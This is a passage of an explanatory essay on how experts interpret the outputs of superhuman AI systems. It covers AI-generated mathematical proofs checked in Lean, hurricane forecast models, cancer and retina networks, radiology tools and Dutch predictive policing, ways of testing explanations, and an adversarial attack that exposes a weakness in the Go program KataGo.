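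Someone explaining the paper therefore can't assume that Lean has checked each lemma, and has to read it as sceptically as any other new paper. The Lean code is reliable but even harder to read. An interpreter who moves between the paper and the code may explain an argument that differs from both and that nobody has checked.

An explanation that doesn't follow the AI's route would be less of a problem in mathematics than in chess. A chess commentator's reason for an engine's move may be a rationalisation, and viewers can't easily find out. A mathematician's explanation can itself be a complete proof, which colleagues can check or formalise in Lean whatever route the AI took.

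### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. He had found it with Anthropic's Claude. According to Hindustan Times, he published about 17 million lines of Lean code without an ordinary paper. The non-profit organisation that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and said the next day that it had full confidence in the proof. CNA puts the length at roughly 250,000 pages, which would take 68 years to read at ten pages a day.

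The length of the code is a poor guide to how hard the idea is, though. Anthropic said in September that Claude had formalized a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days. The Indian Express notes that the code follows a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's proof from the 1990s, which specialists understand well. Lean code has to include every detail, even background that a paper can leave out. A short explanation of the Riemann proof may therefore exist, but nobody will find it by reading the code straight through. A program could trace which intermediate results the final theorem depends on, and a mathematician would then have to judge which of them contain something new.

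### Proofs that people did digest

The November 2026 proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture got a readable explanation almost immediately. The conjecture concerns what quantum computers can gain on random inputs. Most of their dramatic advantages depend on a hidden pattern in the input. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), from the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), gives the example of a famous quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, which exploits a repeating pattern that random inputs almost never have.

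Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had turned this into a question about polynomials. Suppose that a polynomial takes many bits as input, each 0 or 1, and always gives a value between 0 and 1. Its degree d is the largest number of bits that it multiplies together in one term. The influence of a bit is the average squared change in the value when that bit flips. The research paper, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), shows that if the value has a variance of at least ε, some bit has an influence of at least

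(ε/d)⁷

With ε = 0.1 and d = 10, this is only 10⁻¹⁴, but it is the same for a hundred bits as for a billion.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, explains how the conjecture relates to quantum computers. If a quantum algorithm reads its input T times, a polynomial of degree at most 2T gives the probability that it answers yes. An ordinary computer can read an influential bit, put its value into the polynomial, and repeat. Once no influential bit is left, the polynomial is nearly constant, so the computer can use its value to predict the quantum algorithm's answer. This works for most inputs and takes only polynomially more reads than the quantum algorithm.

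PSI found the proof with its own research system and a non-public Anthropic model, and announced it on 6 November. Four computer scientists wrote an exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). Its first version is dated the next day, so they must have had the proof in advance. They organise the argument into four main steps and discuss how each relates to known results. They also prove a weaker bound than the original, because sharpening it would hide the key ideas.

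Blanc and colleagues also present the steps in a helpful order. An overview takes up about 15 of the 27 pages. It starts from the conjecture, introduces an inequality that would imply it, then a second inequality that would imply the first, and so on, down to the most basic lemma. The full proofs follow in the opposite order. A reader therefore knows what each lemma is for before checking it.

The same month, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (2026) simplified the proof further. It derives the statement about polynomials from another theorem, using an inequality published in 2005 and a bound from 2021, so readers who already know those tools have less to learn.

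Aaronson wrote that he had not yet understood the proof. He believed it because of the Lean certificate and because other experts had gone through it, and joked that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He could still explain what the theorem means, which is a separate job from explaining its proof and the one the public mostly needs. When the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead, Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured was impossible. The theorem has no effect on factoring, for example.

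Sometimes the authors make an AI's proof understandable before readers see it. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song solved a problem that had been open for decades. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest possible total length or cost, such as the least cable needed to join a group of towns. Their algorithm finds it without random choices, in time proportional to the size of the network. According to Aaronson's blog, they credited the main ideas entirely to the model GPT-6.2 Astra and described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying.

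An OpenAI model's unit-distance result of May 2026 came with companion remarks by mathematicians. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how often the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. A square grid gives a count that grows only slightly faster than n, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. The model found arrangements in which the count grows at least as fast as n^(1+δ) for some fixed δ > 0. Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, quotes the companion remarks of the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who expected similar successes in many other areas. Alberto says the mathematical community then spent two months slowly digesting the result.

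In July, Anthropic's Fable model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, according to which polynomial maps of a certain kind always have a polynomial inverse. Anyone with the right software can check the counterexample by multiplying it out, but that doesn't explain how Fable found it. Tao worked through the counterexample at length with the help of another model, GPT-5.6, and concluded that Fable was highly unlikely to have found it by brute force.

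Comparing these results with the Navier–Stokes proof is a little unfair. The exposition of the Aaronson–Ambainis proof is 27 pages long, so the argument itself was probably easier to understand. But specialists also had time to study it before the announcement, while OpenAI released the Navier–Stokes paper three days after its agents finished.

### The Yang–Mills committee

OpenAI spent much longer on its next major result and gave only a group of experts access to it. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Solving one of the Millennium Prize problems requires a proof that the theory exists, meaning that it makes mathematical sense without approximations, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof of existence but kept its 1,147 pages private.

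It gave them to a committee of five physicists led by David Gross. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, lists the members in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*. Another member, Arthur Jaffe, had co-written the official description of the prize problem. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before it released anything. A group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI on releasing results called for immediate publication.

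On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicists had checked that the code matched the problem. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof, which they released later in November after much controversy.

So the committee interpreted the theorem rather than the proof. That work requires expertise Lean doesn't have, but it doesn't explain how the argument works. Edward Witten, Jaffe's co-author on the problem description, said the proof builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s, and that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. Witten called the result a very important milestone but doubted that it would change how physicists work.

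In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Woit argues that OpenAI proved only "weak existence", which the official problem description excludes unless other techniques also establish properties of the resulting theory. A weak existence proof takes finer and finer approximations and shows that some selection of them converges to a limit. The proof may establish little about that limit, and a different selection might converge to a different one. The committee judged that OpenAI's proof solved the first half of the problem.

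The dispute is entirely about what the theorem means, since Lean has accepted every step of the proof. Woit is a harsh critic of OpenAI, but anyone can look up the passage on which his main point rests. Outsiders could not examine the theorem while the material was private. Chess players had a similar problem with AlphaZero, which DeepMind never released.

### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

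Tao argues that solving problems has always been a means to other ends. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he said that "further blind optimization of problem-solving alone" now harms mathematics in the long run. He compares open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but are not their destinations. Failed attempts and partial progress can teach more than the final solution, so a machine that goes straight to the answer may cut that exploration short.

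In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a weaker form of a theorem about quantum games. An OpenAI model proved the stronger form in 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that he had learned a lot of mathematics from the problem and wouldn't trade the experience for anything. Aaronson says that some researchers and graduate students built their whole research programmes around his conjecture.

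However, those people keep what they learned, and an AI's proof may contain methods that nobody would have found for years. Nobody knows how much more people would have learned by working on the problem for another decade. Tao's argument is strongest for young mathematicians, who learn by solving problems that the models now solve first.

Manderscheid proposes that doctoral students still solve a problem, but also digest the solution and explain it to others to show that they understand it. He goes too far in thinking that mathematics loses its value without such understanding because nobody can apply what they don't understand. An engineer could run the new spanning-tree algorithm without knowing why it works. Many published theorems also begin with "if the Riemann hypothesis is true", and they now hold without the condition.

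Adapting a method to a new problem takes more than a certificate of correctness. Manderscheid's example is compressed sensing, which lets a scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Its inventors had to understand several areas of mathematics and notice that many scans are very similar.

Others think mathematicians can rely on checked results without understanding them fully. Kevin Buzzard, a leading advocate of Lean at Imperial College London, told Live Science that some papers already have 20 authors who each understand one part, while nobody understands the whole. Human checking has also failed. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Wiles first announced contained a serious flaw. Referees spent years on Tom Hales's proof about the densest way to pack spheres but could not certify the whole proof, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

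Lean is more reliable than a few tired referees at checking whether a theorem is true. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi, objects that truth isn't the only thing mathematicians want from a proof. She asks whether a theorem proved in the woods counts as proven if nobody can understand it. She also values a proof for the intuition it offers and the techniques other people can reuse. Her objection is compatible with Buzzard's view, because mathematicians can use a theorem now and understand its proof later.

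Mathematicians may not have time to digest all the proofs that AI produces. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts. It withdrew three a day later because a sign error in one invalidated an argument and a construction that the other two used. Of the remaining 719 main results, 300 had a Lean version when The Indian Express reported on them, so people still had to check the other 419 for correctness before anyone could safely build on them. If four specialists spent a month digesting each manuscript, the whole set would take about 240 person-years. Marcus writes in *Two critical updates re* that Tao has called this problem "proof indigestion". Mathematicians will have to choose which proofs deserve the effort, which also requires expertise.

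### Can AI write the explanation?

So far, AI systems have been bad at making their proofs understandable without human help. The Navier–Stokes paper is the clearest example. Manderscheid, writing after the Riemann proof of November 2026, says a human mathematician can't understand most of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, and calls AI's mathematical writing quite primitive. This is one experienced mathematician's judgement, but several others told NPR similar things about the Navier–Stokes paper.

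A likely reason is the way these systems work. As Bastounis and his co-authors describe it, the AI revises its code until Lean accepts it. Lean rejects a false step immediately and as often as necessary, but no program can give the AI similar feedback when a reader can no longer follow the proof. A model can therefore get very good at writing proofs without getting much better at explaining them.

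AI does better as an assistant to someone who knows the field. Blanc and colleagues used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the proof and prepare their exposition, and Aaronson called the result beautiful-looking. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that people worked with the model that had found the arguments to prepare manuscripts for the ten results OpenAI announced in August. OpenAI also published the model's narration of its thinking for each result. These narrations might help an interpreter find the key idea, though they may not accurately describe how the model reached the result.

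In these cases, people decided what the reader needed. No published study has compared how well readers understand the same proof from AI-written and human-written explanations, so the size of the difference is unknown.

Speed is no longer an obstacle to explaining a proof. Woit reports that other groups had AI agents writing explanations of the Yang–Mills code within hours of its release. But a translation from Lean into English can go wrong in the same way as one from English into Lean. Bastounis and his co-authors point out that someone would still have to check that the English describes the argument in the code. AI can help with that check. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies between the Navier–Stokes paper and its code, it described each of the two discrepancies in a little over three minutes. But they had told it which passage worried them, and they still found the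 manual checking "delicate and highly time consuming".

Good prose also makes errors harder to notice. Tao told Live Science that weak mathematicians used to be easy to spot because they wrote badly and emphasised the wrong things, but that AI has made this signal unreliable. An AI-written explanation can therefore read well but emphasise a routine lemma, and a reader who doesn't know the field would have no reason to doubt it.

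## What does the role look like in medicine, weather forecasting and policing?

Hurricane forecasters, doctors and police analysts work with models that are often wrong, so they have to decide whether to believe an output before they explain it to anyone. Mathematicians who explain an AI's proof can rely on Lean to confirm that the theorem is true, and a chess second hardly ever has reason to doubt Stockfish. A hurricane forecaster learns within five days whether the decision was correct, but a cancer specialist may have to wait five years, and a police analyst may never find out.

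An expert who can overrule a model improves the results only by correcting more errors than they introduce, which gets harder as the model gets better. In a hypothetical example, a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. An expert who reviews them all corrects 10 of the 20 errors but wrongly rejects 15 of the 80 right answers. Together they are right in 80 + 10 − 15 = 75 cases, fewer than the model alone. If the model were right in only 50 cases, the same expert, working at the same rates, would correct 25 errors and reject about nine right answers, for a total of about 66.

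### A hurricane model that beats the forecasters

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's path and wind speed up to five days ahead. It issues a new forecast every six hours, with a written discussion of the forecaster's reasons.

Forecasters start from about a dozen computer models. The traditional ones solve the physical equations of the atmosphere on supercomputers and usually finish too late for the current forecast. A forecast based on conditions at 12:00 UTC goes out at 15:00, but the main US global model doesn't complete its 12:00 run until about 16:00. The center therefore takes the 06:00 run and shifts it so that its predicted 12:00 position matches the storm's actual position at that time.

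Forecasters also use consensus aids, which combine several models so that their errors partly cancel. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 40 miles too far east, the average is 10 miles off. The center's own aid, HCCA, weights models by their past performance and corrects for their known biases.

The center began using AI models in June 2025, and in 2026 it added Google DeepMind's to some of its consensus aids. In The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, operations chief Dan Brown says individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next. Specialists use their experience to judge which models best capture a particular storm, then blend them. Brown says AI models seem good at quickly predicting shifts in the complex patterns of large-scale wind that steer a storm. A forecaster can learn such strengths from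 a model's record without knowing anything about the network's internals.

Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, compared the official forecasts for 2025 with Google's model on the same set of cases:

| Average error in 2025 | Official forecast | Google's model |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic track, 3 days ahead (nautical miles) | 81.4 | 66.5 |
| Atlantic track, 5 days ahead | 168.5 | 173.1 |
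| Eastern Pacific track, 3 days ahead | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| Eastern Pacific track, 5 days ahead | 111.9 | 87.3 |
| Atlantic wind speed, 3 days ahead (knots) | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Atlantic wind speed, 5 days ahead | 20.4 | 21.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 3 days ahead | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 5 days ahead | 14.2 | 16.7 |

The model outperformed the forecasters on track, except at the longest range in the Atlantic, but not on wind speed. Cangialosi and colleagues, most of whom work at the center, call its lead on Atlantic tracks slight. That seems too modest, since its errors were 15% to 18% smaller for forecasts one to three days ahead.

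The center measures skill against a simple baseline that knows only the storm's recent motion and how past storms behaved:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For Atlantic tracks three days ahead, the baseline had an error of 293.5 nautical miles. Measured against that baseline, Google's model had a skill of 77%, the official forecast 72%, and the main US physics-based model, with an error of 128.6 nautical miles, 56%.

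A DeepMind paper in *Nature* reported in August 2026 that the model gains about a day, making its three-day forecasts as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The 2025 Atlantic figures fit that claim. Google's model was off by 66.5 miles at three days, and the leading European physics-based model was off by 65.2 miles at two. But the official forecast was already better than any single physics-based model, and Google's model gained only about nine hours over it.

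The forecasters could see AI guidance for much of the 2025 season, although it did not always arrive in time. On average, they would have predicted storm tracks more accurately by copying Google's model than by blending it with others. They could hardly have known this in advance, because the model had no record yet, and in any season one of a dozen models will turn out to have been the best one to copy. The sample was also small, with only 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic and 49 in the eastern Pacific, many of them for the same storms.

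Hindsight is a weaker excuse for 2026, because the same model won again. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that up to 6 September, the model's five-day track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official ones. Its wind speed forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones, and HCCA's were better than both. These figures combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, and the Atlantic contributed little. WFTV's *NOAA report shows 2026 hurricane season shattered records* reports that the Atlantic's only hurricane of the year, Isaias, came in October.

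### What the forecasters still add

A forecaster has to know which part of a model's output to believe. The European forecasting centre's AI model predicted storm tracks about as well as Google's in 2025, but its wind speeds were worse than a guess based on past storms. In August 2026 its developers introduced a correction that cut the wind-speed error to a third in tests on the 2025 storms. The correction works only on the model's single forecast, but professionals rely more on its ensembles, which are sets of many slightly different forecasts. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) makes the same general point about Isaias, which Google's model forecast very well.

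Forecasters are also better than most models at predicting rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. The center scores these forecasts as

hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

A forecaster with six hits, four misses and five false alarms would score 0.4. For storms that intensified rapidly from 2023 to 2025, the official forecasts scored higher than the models available at the time. Google's model joined the comparison only in 2025, so the official forecasts mainly beat older models.

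Forecasters and Google's model did well together on Hurricane Melissa, which struck Jamaica in October 2025. According to NOAA, the center's parent agency, the forecasters predicted five days before landfall that Melissa would rapidly become a Category 4 hurricane. A day later, they predicted its track over western Jamaica to within 11 nautical miles. Google's model predicted the track as well as the official forecast did, or slightly better.

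The center also deliberately gives up a little accuracy for consistency. A model may move a storm's predicted path back and forth every six or twelve hours, but officials can't order and cancel evacuations that often. Forecasters therefore wait to see whether a shift is a real trend, then adjust the forecast gradually. Poker players make a similar trade when they choose a slightly weaker strategy that is simple enough to follow.

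When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, Google's model had the smallest average track error, but its forecasts jumped around before settling on a more easterly path. The official forecast moved steadily east, and James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, thought it had settled on the right track faster than the model. Someone deciding whether to evacuate might well have preferred the official forecast, even though it was less accurate on average. But one storm can't show how often waiting for confirmation helps, and a forecaster who waits will sometimes be late to predict a shift that the model got right immediately.

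Anicker doubted that people would keep a central place in fields valued mainly for their results. Hurricane forecasting is such a field, and people still issue the forecasts. The case for keeping them now depends less on whether they predict a storm's path more accurately than models do, and more on their ability to judge its strength, spot bad model output and keep the forecast steady.

### Tumours next to fat

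Doctors wait much longer than forecasters to see whether a prediction comes true, but researchers can shorten the wait by using old cases. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) built a network that predicts survival from microscope slides of tumours. They developed it on 27,300 slides from 3,652 cases and tested it on two further groups of 1,239 and 738 cases.

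The network scored 0.70 and 0.69 on a measure called AUC. Roughly, if one patient died of the cancer within five years and another did not, the network gave the first a higher risk 70% of the time. A coin toss would score 0.5, so the network was useful but often wrong. It also improved on predictions from nine facts that doctors already record, so it had found information that those facts did not contain. These results do not show that it outperformed an experienced pathologist (a doctor who examines tissue).

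The researchers then looked for visible features that might explain the network's scores, and found that tumour cells close to fat were associated with high risk. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, compared this feature with direct contact between tumour and fat cells at the tumour's edge, which pathologists had described independently. The two features overlap substantially, and pathologists can learn to score the one found through the network.

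The overlap makes the discovery less original but more believable. A network can learn a quirk of how one hospital prepares its slides, and a pathologist can see a pattern that isn't there, but the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. A 2026 meta-analysis, *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, reports that several other networks have also linked contact between tumour and fat to poor outcomes.

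Much of what such networks respond to was already known. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) examined more than 4,000 patients from four international groups. Tumours with high risk scores more often had known warning signs, such as spread to the lymph nodes, dead tissue within the tumour, and small clusters of cells breaking away from its edge. They were also more often in contact with fat.

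The pathologists record only whether there is contact, while the machine-derived feature also distinguishes widespread contact, which carries a higher risk, from contact in a few places. The yes-or-no score is less detailed, but doctors can apply it consistently to the slides they already prepare, without a special stain.

This is one of the clearest cases of people taking a usable idea from a network. Once pathologists can recognise the feature, they can compare it with patients' survival directly, so it no longer matters whether the network relied on it. The remaining doubts are medical. All the studies in the meta-analysis used past patients, whose slides and treatment varied. A link with survival also doesn't show that fat helps a tumour grow, since a tumour that touches fat may simply have spread further. That question matters to researchers who want to treat the cause, but doctors can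 estimate a patient's risk without answering it.

Networks may supply more features of this kind. *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023), another study of colorectal cancer, found that machine-learned features were associated with spread to the lymph nodes even after accounting for known risk factors.

### A difference that doctors cannot see

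Eye doctors know of no reliable way to tell a man's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, from a woman's. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (2021) describes a neural network that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. Doctors with no programming experience trained it on 84,743 photographs from the UK Biobank, a large health database. It was right for 86.5% of the test photographs from the same database and 78.6% of 252 photographs from an eye hospital.

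The network therefore outperforms doctors, but clinics don't need it for this task because a doctor can ask the patient. The task is useful for studying explanations because the right answer is known for every photograph. In the grandmaster study, by contrast, an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's, which left some doubt about what the players had learned.

On the hospital photographs, the network's accuracy was 85.4% in healthy eyes but only 69.4% in eyes with disease of the fovea, the small central area responsible for sharp vision. The network may therefore get some of its information from the fovea. But patients with a diseased fovea may also differ in other ways, such as age or the quality of their photographs.

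Even if the fovea matters, a doctor still doesn't know what to look for there. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a network's output, have the same problem. For networks that predict risk factors for heart disease, these maps have mainly highlighted the retina's blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. *Cardiovascular Disease Risk Assessment from Retinal Fundus Images Using a CSP-ConvNext Model* (2026) describes these maps as insufficient for clinical decisions on their own. A highlighted vessel could have mattered because of its width, branching or colour, and each would give a doctor a different rule.

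### Radiologists who questioned a tool

In ordinary hospital work, a doctor usually has minutes to decide about one patient. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina spent ten months in a large US teaching hospital, starting in January 2019. They observed 40 radiologists in three departments and documented more than 1,000 diagnoses.

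Each department used a neural-network tool that gave answers without reasons. The radiologists formed their own judgement before looking at the tool's answer, unlike chess commentators who check the evaluation bar before they speak. In all three departments, the tool's answer differed from their judgement in most cases, which at first made them less certain.

Only the lung specialists regularly used the tool's answers. They worked from CT scans, which show the chest in hundreds of thin slices. When the tool marked a spot they had not noticed, they followed it through the neighbouring slices to see whether it continued, like a blood vessel, or stopped, like a nodule that might be cancer. They also changed the contrast and compared the scan with older ones. One radiologist checked three unexpected marks this way, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis.

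These checks could show whether the tool had marked a spot correctly, which is what matters for the patient, but not why it had marked that spot. The radiologist could explain the diagnosis to another doctor without mentioning the tool.

Breast specialists saw more than 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on each. The tool often marked harmless calcium deposits, and they usually dismissed its marks after a quick look. The third department estimated children's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard image per year of age. The tool gave answers such as "11 years 8 months", which the radiologists had no way to check. When they disagreed with it, they could only look at the same X-ray and book again, and they rarely changed their minds.

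Published tests had found that the bone-age tool agreed with specialists in over 95% of cases, despite the disagreement in most cases at the hospital. The tests covered only whether a child's bone age was normal, and two readers can agree that it is even when their estimates differ by a year.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference between departments: how much the tool reduced the radiologists' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how much other evidence they could examine. All three favoured the lung specialists over at least one other group, and a study of three departments can't isolate the effect of each. The third reason has the clearest consequence for interpreters, because nobody can question an output without some evidence from outside the model.

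The study also can't show that the lung specialists made better diagnoses, because the hospital seldom learned patients' long-term outcomes. In one case, a radiologist called a woman back about a spot that the breast tool had not marked, and a colleague judged it harmless a week later. The tool may have been right, but only her later health could confirm it.

None of the three tools had been shown to outperform radiologists. In published research, the lung and breast tools performed about as well as people, and the main evidence for the bone-age tool was that it agreed with them. The technology has since improved, and Knowable Magazine now describes radiologists as working with AI that matches or exceeds their performance.

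As tools improve, questioning their output becomes harder to justify on average, but their remaining errors can still do harm. Bernstein, who studies how radiologists work with AI, told AJMC (2026) that there is emerging evidence that radiologists are more accurate overall with AI. But when the AI is wrong, it can lead them into errors they would not have made alone.

### Police analysts who replaced the model

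The Dutch police went further and gave the job of interpreting a model to a separate group of staff. Their Crime Anticipation System (CAS) predicted where and when crimes such as burglary and car theft were most likely. Data scientists built it, and police managers were supposed to use it to plan patrols. "Intelligence officers", who had previously searched databases for colleagues, had to explain it. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is based on 31 months of following these officers.

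CAS divided the country into small squares and used 47 variables for each, such as the average house price and the time since the last burglary. It estimated the probability p of a crime with logistic regression, a standard statistical method:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₄₇x₄₇

Here each x is the value of a variable and each w is its weight. Anyone with the weights can multiply each one by its variable's value and list the largest contributions, much as Stockfish's old evaluation showed how much king safety added to a rating. The officers asked for something like this, and one said that even the top three variables would help. The data scientists sent a list of all the variables, without how much each contributed, and said the calculation was probably beyond human reasoning.

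That answer is hard to accept for a weighted sum, because each variable's contribution can be listed. The list would have been imperfect, since CAS updated itself every week and the contributions of related variables can be divided among them arbitrarily. But the officers' difficulty came at least partly from the organisation, which put the model's builders in a different building and had them meet the officers about twice a year.

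At first the officers copied out the predictions, which took 168 menu selections a week. The managers found the lists too long to use. The officers then tried to work out the reasons for the predictions, and in one case they probably succeeded. CAS often predicted burglaries in the morning. If residents leave at 08:00 and find a broken window at 18:00, the police report gives the whole period. The officers concluded that CAS used only the start of it. This explanation of the model exposed a likely error. The data scientists rejected the officers' proposed correction and called their own method the only scientifically proven one.

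The officers had more success with the managers. They cut the list from an average of 28 time slots to five and from 56 locations to two, and removed predictions that made no sense to them. They added reasons, such as outdated locks or a nearby centre for former prisoners, and sometimes named possible suspects. Those suspects can't have been the reason for any prediction, because the data scientists had kept data about individuals out of CAS. Naming them was therefore a rationalisation of the model's output, though the names may still have helped patrols.

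Eventually the officers asked their local IT desk for a spreadsheet tool that stored and analysed past police reports. They then made their own recommendations and used CAS mainly to check whether its output matched. The head of their department advised against telling the managers which tools the officers had used. The managers received a single slide of advice with no source given, and usually followed it.

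Burglaries in the area fell by 47% in one year, and the station won an award. The managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, but criminals may have turned to other crimes, such as online fraud. The study did not measure the accuracy of CAS or of the officers' alternatives, so it gives no evidence that the system outperformed the people using it or that they were right to replace it.

Measuring accuracy would have been difficult anyway. If the police patrol a predicted street and no burglary happens, the patrol may have deterred the burglar or the prediction may have been wrong. To tell the two apart, the police would have to pick some predicted streets at random and send no extra patrols there.

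Only the intelligence officers knew that CAS had come to play a smaller part in their advice. A manager who trusted the advice because it seemed to come from an algorithm was relying more than expected on the officers' own judgement, and could not have learned this from the slide.

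## How can an interpreter's explanation be tested, and where has it failed?

The police managers could not check the reasons on their slide. Someone with access to a model can test an explanation of it in four ways, and each test supports a different claim.

| Test | What passing it supports |
|---|---|
| Prediction: the explanation predicts the model's choices in new cases | It describes how the model behaves |
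| Intervention: changing the stated reason, and nothing else, changes the choice | The choice depends on that reason |
| Teaching: people who study the explanation do better in new cases | People can use it |
| Attack: it survives a search for exceptions and the arrival of a stronger model | It holds beyond the cases that suggested it |

An explanation can pass one test and fail another. Nielsen's team got a usable chess idea from a guess about AlphaZero that Sadler thought was unfounded. The Dutch officers' explanations, which named suspects, would fail the intervention test because CAS held no data about individuals.

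### Predicting a pawn move

In an invented example, an interpreter studies an engine's games and proposes a rule that the engine advances its rook's pawn when the enemy king has castled on that side. A colleague tests the rule on 80 positions the interpreter has never seen. The engine advances the pawn in 20 of the 40 positions where the rule predicts the advance (50%) and in 6 of the 40 where it doesn't (15%).

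The difference is 35 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, so the 95% confidence interval is about 16 to 54 points. It is unlikely to be due to chance, and the rule does describe something about how the engine plays.

The rule is much less useful for predicting single moves. A student who follows it will be right in 20 + 34 = 54 of the 80 positions, but so will a student who doesn't know the rule and always predicts that the pawn will stay where it is. An interpreter who reports only the 50% and the 15% makes the rule look more powerful than it is.

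The result also doesn't show that the king's position is the engine's reason. Suppose the colleague goes back and notes whether pawns block the centre of the board:

| | King on that side | King elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked centre | 20 of 30 | 6 of 9 |
| Open centre | 0 of 10 | 0 of 31 |
| All positions | 20 of 40 | 6 of 40 |

Wherever the king is, the engine advances the pawn in two-thirds of the positions with a blocked centre and in none with an open centre. The king's position seemed to matter only because the centre was blocked more often when the king was on that side. Sorting the positions this way reveals a rival explanation only if someone thinks of it, and the blocked centre might itself only correlate with the real cause.

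### Changing the stated reason

A more direct check is to move only the king and see whether the engine still advances the pawn. The researchers who probed AlphaZero pointed out that this is hard to do cleanly in chess. It is often easier in Go, where swapping one stone's colour can have little effect on the rest of the position.

People often explain a neural network with a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the input that influenced the network most, without testing the explanation. In 2019 Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen reviewed how researchers had used these maps to explain programs that play Atari games. They found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to disprove by observation.

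One of their examples was Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A good player digs a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it. If a map highlights the area around the tunnel, one possible explanation is that the program has learned to aim for tunnels. Atrey and her co-authors tested this explanation by moving the tunnel along the wall. The highlighting should have moved with the tunnel if the explanation were right, but it did not reliably do so.

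The same problem would arise with the knight that Sindarov gave up a rook to capture. A map that highlighted the knight would fit every reason people gave for the sacrifice.

Atrey and her colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest ideas that someone then tests. The 2021 knot theorem is a good example. A similar method only suggested where to look, and the mathematicians then proved the theorem.

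### Learners and exceptions

A fair teaching test needs a control group that studies the same positions for the same length of time without the explanation. Otherwise any improvement could come from practice, which is one of the doubts about the results of the four grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves. Even a clear success would not show that the explanation is faithful to the model.

People looking for exceptions to an explanation need to construct unusual cases, because ordinary cases may not include any. The first guess about knots, for example, failed only on knots built to break it. Even a formal check can miss an error in an explanation if it checks something else, as when Lean verified a different argument from the one in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper.

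A stronger model can overturn a claim about the game, but not a claim about the older model. Later backgammon programs narrowed the lesson players could draw from TD-Gammon's opening move, but their results are not evidence about why TD-Gammon played it.

### A ring of stones that KataGo fails to defend

The best-documented failure to understand a superhuman game program concerns KataGo, which most South Korean Go professionals study. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker could look up KataGo's evaluation of any position but could not read the numbers inside KataGo's network. It learned only from games against KataGo, so it never had to become good at Go in general.

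The first attacker exploited a scoring technicality. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the rules for computer Go. The researchers then stopped KataGo from doing this and trained a new attacker, which found a much more serious weakness.

A Go player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. These points are called the group's liberties. The attack has three stages:

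1. The attacker places a small group where KataGo is strong. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join up in a ring.
2. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from outside.
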